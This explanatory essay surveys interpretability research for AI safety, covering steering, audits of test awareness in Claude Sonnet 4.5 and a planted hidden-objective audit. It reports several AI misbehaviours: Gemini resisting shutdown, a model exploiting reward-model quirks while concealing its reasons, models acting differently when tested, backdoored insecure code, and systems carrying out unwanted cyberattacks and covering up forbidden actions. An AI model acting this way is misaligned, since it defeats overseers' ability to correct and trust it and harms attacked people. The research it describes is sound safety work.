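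One of the puzzles shows what there was to learn. The grandmaster moves a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that advance, White would be losing.

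The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the four after studying. It is hard to tell how much of the concept the player understood, because nobody can state it exactly. Schut and colleagues describe it loosely, as the use of tactical threats for longer-term aims, and admit that what its puzzles have in common may not be clear. The players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying, but they could have grasped the whole concept, part of it, or a simpler idea that happens to suggest the same moves.

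In a harder test, players would change a position so that the plan stops working, explain why it fails, and check their answer against AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar teaching method, in which players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. Orgad and colleagues count the chess study among the relatively few interpretability results with a concrete and tested use. The study deserves that description as a way to train chess players, even if it is still unclear whether the players understand what they learned.

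### Solutions that people cannot follow

Mario Krenn, a physicist in Tübingen who studies what AI can do for physics, worries that understanding will become the exception. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, in which Krenn predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

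Some evidence suggests that networks move away from human concepts as they compute. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The researchers describe the deeper representations as alien. That is possible, but a low score for a human concept does not show what has replaced it, and the network may also drop information about the centre once it has used it to choose a move.

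Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the chess study, wants to teach people at least part of what networks have learned. Kim borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's concept of the zone of proximal development, which covers what learners can do with help but not yet alone. The study therefore recruited very strong players, since AlphaZero's ideas were more likely to be just beyond their reach than far beyond it.

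The method may not transfer easily to science. As Newsroom America reports, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with methods they could not fully explain to their peers. A grandmaster who senses the right move can win with it without explaining why, but a physicist with a similar feel for the right equation would still have to persuade people who don't share it.

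The antibiotic and Alzheimer's cases avoided this difficulty because chemists already had words for parts of molecules and biologists could already measure fragments of DNA. Krenn's worry applies most where no such vocabulary exists. Experiments could still confirm that a solution works even if nobody understands it, as they did for a drug without anyone needing to know why the model had picked it. Doctors also used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, but they wanted to relieve pain, while physicists in Krenn's position want the explanation itself.

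## The aim of making advanced AI safe: full understanding or useful tools

Researchers who want to make advanced AI safe also disagree about how well they need to understand it. Some are content with tools that catch or reduce bad behaviour in current models. Others think nobody can rely on a very capable system without knowing how it works.

Tests on suitable images could reveal that a model relies on a hospital tag in an X-ray. Safety researchers worry more about a capable system that behaves well in tests for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Suppose training has made one model honest and has made another give honest answers only because they score well. Both pass every test of honesty. They differ only in the cases developers most need to know about, where a dishonest answer would score better or nobody is scoring the answers.

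### What a passed test leaves open

Running more tests doesn't solve this. If a model fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After a model passes 1,000 tests in a row, a developer can be fairly confident that it would fail fewer than 0.3% of further tests. But that estimate applies only to situations like the tests, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each.

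Barez and colleagues also describe more ordinary weaknesses of benchmarks. Benchmark questions can appear in a model's training text, and even one copy can inflate the score. Models also reach top scores on many benchmarks long before they have the broader ability people wanted to measure.

Developers sometimes retrain a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for cyberattacks, and then test it on the subject. A low score does not show whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Shone and Dunlap studied open models retrained in this way. They found, partly by examining the models' neurons, that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

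Other evidence suggests that examining a model's internals can reveal what tests miss. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to write insecure code whenever a prompt contained a particular cue, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behavior. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes could detect from the activations whether the cue had triggered it, with an AUC above 0.99. The score is impressive, but the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for, so a fault that arises on its own may be harder to detect.

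### Six research programmes

Barez and colleagues sort current research into six programmes, which they call orientations. The programmes share many methods and differ mainly in what their researchers want and are willing to assume.

| Programme | Goal | Main assumption | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety tools that help soon | Partial understanding is enough | Results on tasks that stand in for future problems |
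| Ambitious | A complete account of how a model computes | Only full understanding can rule out hidden faults | Explanations that are faithful and predict what the model does |
| Developmental | An account of how abilities form in training | Training leaves measurable signs of what a model is learning | Agreement between those signs and the mechanisms that form |
| Across time | Control over what a model becomes | Bad behaviour has causes in training that people can find and change | Accurate forecasts and effective changes to training |
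| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | A model has information about itself that outsiders struggle to recover | Agreement between its reports and its mechanisms |
| Automated | Analysis of very large models by machine | Human labour is the bottleneck | Coverage, scale and faithfulness |

Work "across time" is meant to prevent faults, so it may not need to explain a finished model. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million words and word parts about it.

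The introspective programme has the most convenient method, since anyone can ask a chat model why it gave an answer. Models trained to disclose a hidden objective can do so accurately, but Barez and colleagues warn that a model's own report can't rule out a hidden objective. The automated programme includes agents that describe neurons, like those at Goodfire. Its main risk is that an agent that makes a mistake about one neuron will repeat it across thousands more.

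Barez and colleagues also rate how well each programme would stand up to a deceptive model. They rate the ambitious programme highest, the pragmatic one in the middle, and the introspective and automated ones low. These ratings are judgments, and the highest is for a kind of understanding that nobody yet has of any large model. Supporters of the ambitious and pragmatic programmes have disagreed most openly, partly because they compete for the same researchers.

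### The case for full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for understanding models in his widely read essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would be likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of models, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. This goal falls short of fully explaining a model, but it is much broader than detecting one kind of fault.

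Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the aim of full understanding in December 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarise the argument, partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of later systems, because the danger may lie in what nobody has examined. Only a transparent theory of the model's internal algorithms would let people rule that danger out. Such a theory should also help with untested situations, just as knowing how a bridge carries its load helps an engineer judge whether it can carry a heavier lorry.

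Critics often complain that this programme gives researchers no way to tell whether they are getting closer. In response, Gao proposes measuring progress with loose standards and tightening them as methods improve. One standard is that someone should be able to predict a feature's activations from its description alone. Another is that the parts of a proposed circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Most published circuits would fail a strict version of the second standard because language models readily compensate for missing parts.

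Researchers can also build models that are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They looked for circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. But such models take far more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability.

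Explanations of even very small networks have needed repeated revision, which is a reason for caution. Several teams studied networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of shuffling a few objects. One team proposed an account of the networks' algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third found gaps in both and proposed a broader account that covered them. Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that any explanation is only the best one so far. Each account covered more than the last, which is a kind of progress, but a developer who needs to rule out a hidden fault can't wait for an unknown number of revisions.

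The computation required is another obstacle. Training a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs, can take thousands of GPU hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, and the largest commercial models are many times bigger.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried for years to fully reverse-engineer models before it changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why. The team wants to help things go well when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrives. Its argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some without the others.

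One of the team's premises is that its work should pay off within about ten years. It especially values results within two to five years, in case AGI comes that soon. Someone who expects many decades has less reason to hurry. The team replies that frequent feedback speeds up research on any timescale, which is plausible but hard to test because nobody can rerun a field's history without that feedback.

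Another premise is that complete reverse-engineering still looks far off. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Leading models also now write long chains of reasoning and use software tools, while most methods explain only a single next word. The team still regards the ambitious programme as one bet among several. If Cammarata's later argument about neurons holds, it removes the problem of autoencoder errors but doesn't help much with self-repair or long chains of reasoning.

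The team also believes that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves and need objective tasks to prevent this. Researchers can't study future models, so they use a proxy task, which is a problem on a current model that resembles the problem they expect to face. One example is finding a goal that someone else planted in a model. The task is a good proxy only if success would make the researchers more confident about the real problem.

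The evidence for this comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed activations with only a few active items. The scores improved, but the researchers didn't know what a better score would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tasks. They had expected a probe built on a few readable dictionary items to handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary linear probe, because readable features seemed less likely to depend on accidents of the training data. The ordinary probe did better in a test on recognising harmful requests. The team says its prediction was largely false, in line with the results of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and reports similarly poor results for making models forget things.

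Sparse autoencoders did better at suggesting things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers used them to find that a language model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or place in its input. Changing that representation could make the model invent facts about unknown people or claim ignorance of familiar ones. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for exploring, but that someone who already knows what to look for should collect labelled examples and train a probe. It moved most of its effort elsewhere because the results hadn't justified the amount of work the field was putting into the method.

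The last premise is that researchers should try simple methods before elaborate ones. While working through a list of maths problems in one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented a shutdown that was due before it had finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

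### Steering and the AxBench results

The team's most important example depends on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs. The weights stay the same. To find the direction, researchers usually write $k$ pairs of texts that differ in the quality they care about, run the model on each text, and average the differences in its activations at one layer:

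$$v=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\big),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two texts in a pair, $h$ is an activation during later use, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the quality.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that agrees with users too readily. It advises a user who has fainted at home to go to the hospital, but reverses its advice when the user says it was probably just stress. To correct this, researchers could pair texts in which an adviser holds to an honest assessment with texts in which the adviser gives in, then add the resulting direction to the model's activations whenever the chatbot writes an answer. This takes little computation, but a direction found with one set of texts often works less well on related tasks.

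Steering is also often worse than simply asking. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, had Gemma 2 models follow ordinary instructions while bringing in a chosen concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score was

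$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1r+\frac1f}$$

with a score of 0 if any rating was 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A method that forces the concept in so hard that the text turns to nonsense therefore gets nothing. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, which means further training of the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench as a reason to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives as well as with one another. The ranking of steering methods could still change. Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that single neurons, chosen by their meanings, steered open models about as well as trained methods did. AxBench also tested only things a user can ask for in a prompt. Safety researchers want to change some things that prompting may not change, because a model may not treat an instruction as true or may be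 unable to control the thing in question.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

One example is whether a model thinks it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misalignment, which is behaviour that goes against what the developers intend or consider ethical. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, which seemed to be why it chose the most ethical action.

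Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and his team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested. This only partly suppressed the awareness, but the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind sees the case as support for the whole pragmatic argument, because a simple method, used with very incomplete understanding, restored a safety test that had stopped working.

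It is hard to know what the steering changed, because a pair of prompts can differ in more than one way, and the direction may represent more than awareness of a test. Suppose two hypothetical models have activations that record whether the situation looks like a test ($t$) and how cautious the model is being ($c$). Model A misbehaves whenever $t$ is 0, and Model B misbehaves whenever $c$ is 0. The researchers' direction happens to contain both, so subtracting it sets both to 0.

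| Situation | $t$ | $c$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 | 1 | Behaves | Behaves |
| Test with steering | 0 | 0 | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |
| Real use | 0 | 1 | Misbehaves | Behaves |

Steering makes both models misbehave, but only Model A had been behaving well because of the test. Model B misbehaves as a side effect of the steering. This is the same problem as with the neuron that could be for doctors or for men, and here the confounding is in the researchers' own pair of prompts.

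Google DeepMind acknowledges the problem and calls it a core difficulty of this kind of work. For example, steering with several directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it might be in a test but did not make it misbehave. The model may still have recognised the test and merely stopped saying so. Or those directions may have removed the awareness, and the ones that produced misbehaviour may also have had some other effect. Researchers can narrow this down by steering with random directions of the same size and directions from many different pairs of prompts. If only directions related to testing raise the rate of misbehaviour, a side effect becomes a less likely explanation.

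The 8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave with real users, who don't steer it and mostly don't put it in situations designed to tempt it. The audit much better supports the weaker conclusion that nobody should have read the 0% as a sign that the model was aligned. That was the conclusion Anthropic most needed when deciding how far to trust its tests.

### Finding a planted objective

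The Sonnet audit had no known answer against which to check its findings. Earlier in 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had set up an audit that did, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned would score well with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. They taught it that these graders had certain quirks, which they had invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model then exploited the quirks, including some it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and did not disclose its reasons.

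Four teams that knew nothing about the objective investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, questions designed to draw out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is some of the best evidence that access beyond prompting helps an audit, because people who didn't know the answer had to find it. But it doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed. The three successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the graders' quirks, so an auditor might have found the objective by reading alone. Only one team worked in the restricted condition, so skill or luck could also explain part of the difference. The planted objective was also unusually well documented,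 and a goal that arose by accident would probably leave less evidence.

Later work tries to separate these things. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool made of two language models. One, $V$, turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other, $R$, tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

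$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it on an automated version of the auditing task, and could succeed without the training data. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The tool's training favors descriptions that are useful for reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

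The evidence for such tools is still mixed. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a related kind of tool gave auditing agents no clear advantage over agents that only asked the model questions. But Shone and Dunlap found that comparing a retrained model's neurons with those of the original helped an auditor discover what the retraining had planted. That method requires the original model, which outside auditors, unlike developers, often don't have.

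### What useful tools can miss

The strongest case against settling for useful tools is that they can't show a fault to be absent. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, equally likely to be anywhere in its computations. They examine 30% of the computations, with a method that never misses, and find nothing. The chance that the mechanism exists is now

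$$\frac{0.10\times0.70}{0.10\times0.70+0.90}\approx7.2\%$$

If they had examined 95%, it would have fallen to about 0.6%. This invented example overstates what the tools can do, because nobody knows what share of a large model's computations a search has covered, and no current method finds everything in the part it covers.

Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that inspects the 1,000 features most related to malicious behaviour, finds nothing that causes deception, and declares the model safer. A feature with a harmless description might still contribute to deception, but the team would not have inspected it. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to report which components they examined and how, so that readers don't take a failure to find a deceptive circuit in those components as proof that none exists.

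Google DeepMind largely accepts this. In a companion post, it describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, and chooses aims that don't need completeness. One is to gather evidence about a single event without proving anything about the rest of the model, which the post calls "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, the developers need to know whether it did so on purpose or by mistake, because a deliberate flaw would call for a much more serious response.

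This is a sensible use of incomplete tools, but it addresses a different question from Amodei's. Investigators can start only after something has happened, while a developer about to release a model wants to know whether something will. The pragmatic programme offers better tests and extra warning signs for that decision. The ambitious programme would offer more if it succeeded, but full understanding isn't available to a developer who has to decide this year. That developer can either rely on behavioural tests alone or add a partial view of the model's internals, and the Sonnet audit is a good argument for adding it.

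Researchers may get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector might learn to spot only the cases in which a model openly writes that it should lie. It would get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases but miss the lies that matter. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers keep asking how their task could diverge from the real aim, and change the task when it does.

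Lindsey is warier of targets. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team prefers to explore puzzling behaviour freely and uses an objective task only as a check at the end. The team began steering Sonnet 4.5 out of curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Searching for the direction that produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because for almost any model, enough searching would probably find a direction that causes misbehaviour. Google DeepMind thinks this freedom suits a team with unusual judgment and early access to new models, and advises most other teams to limit an exploration to about two weeks unless it produces something they can test.

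### Anthropic's shift

By the end of 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in the same direction. Its main project had been to decompose models into readable parts and describe how the parts work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has turned over the past year mostly to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research, including work that describes models' thinking at levels other than individual parts.

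One of Lindsey's reasons is a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led to the decision. These incidents resemble the single events that Google DeepMind had in mind a year earlier.

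The other main reason, which complicates the advice to begin with simple methods, is that the simplest one may keep getting less reliable. Reading the model's written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour over the shutdown, but it works only if the model writes down the thoughts that matter. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, researchers will need to read activations for practical reasons and not only out of scientific ambition.

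Anthropic gives urgency as its reason for changing priorities, so the change doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. But the change leaves the ambitious programme with fewer people at one of the companies that had done most to support it, a year before Amodei's target date.

### Judging research by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose a standard that could apply to both programmes. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how much evidence it gives that the action helps. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John rates low on both scales, while Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 rates high on both because it changed how people interpreted a safety test before a release.

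A method that changes a model should outperform prompting and fine-tuning, work on other models and in other settings, and leave unrelated abilities intact. Researchers should test the proposed action themselves on large models and realistic data. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

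David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, objects that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful, and defends research driven by curiosity. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work is necessary, but want the field to track what its findings make possible, without requiring every paper to have an immediate use. They cite the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, which lets a model continue a sequence such as "ABABA". The researchers who found them wanted to know how language models pick up patterns from a prompt. The discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a kind of language model without attention heads.

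Orgad and colleagues also count improvements in performance as useful actions, while some safety researchers count only safety and worry that the same insights will make models more powerful. It is harder to judge whether an action was useful when the goal is safety. A developer who uses an interpretability method to make a model more accurate can measure the accuracy the next day. Releasing a model because an audit found nothing is also acting on a result, but if the fault the audit looked for is rare, years may pass before anyone learns whether the decision was right.
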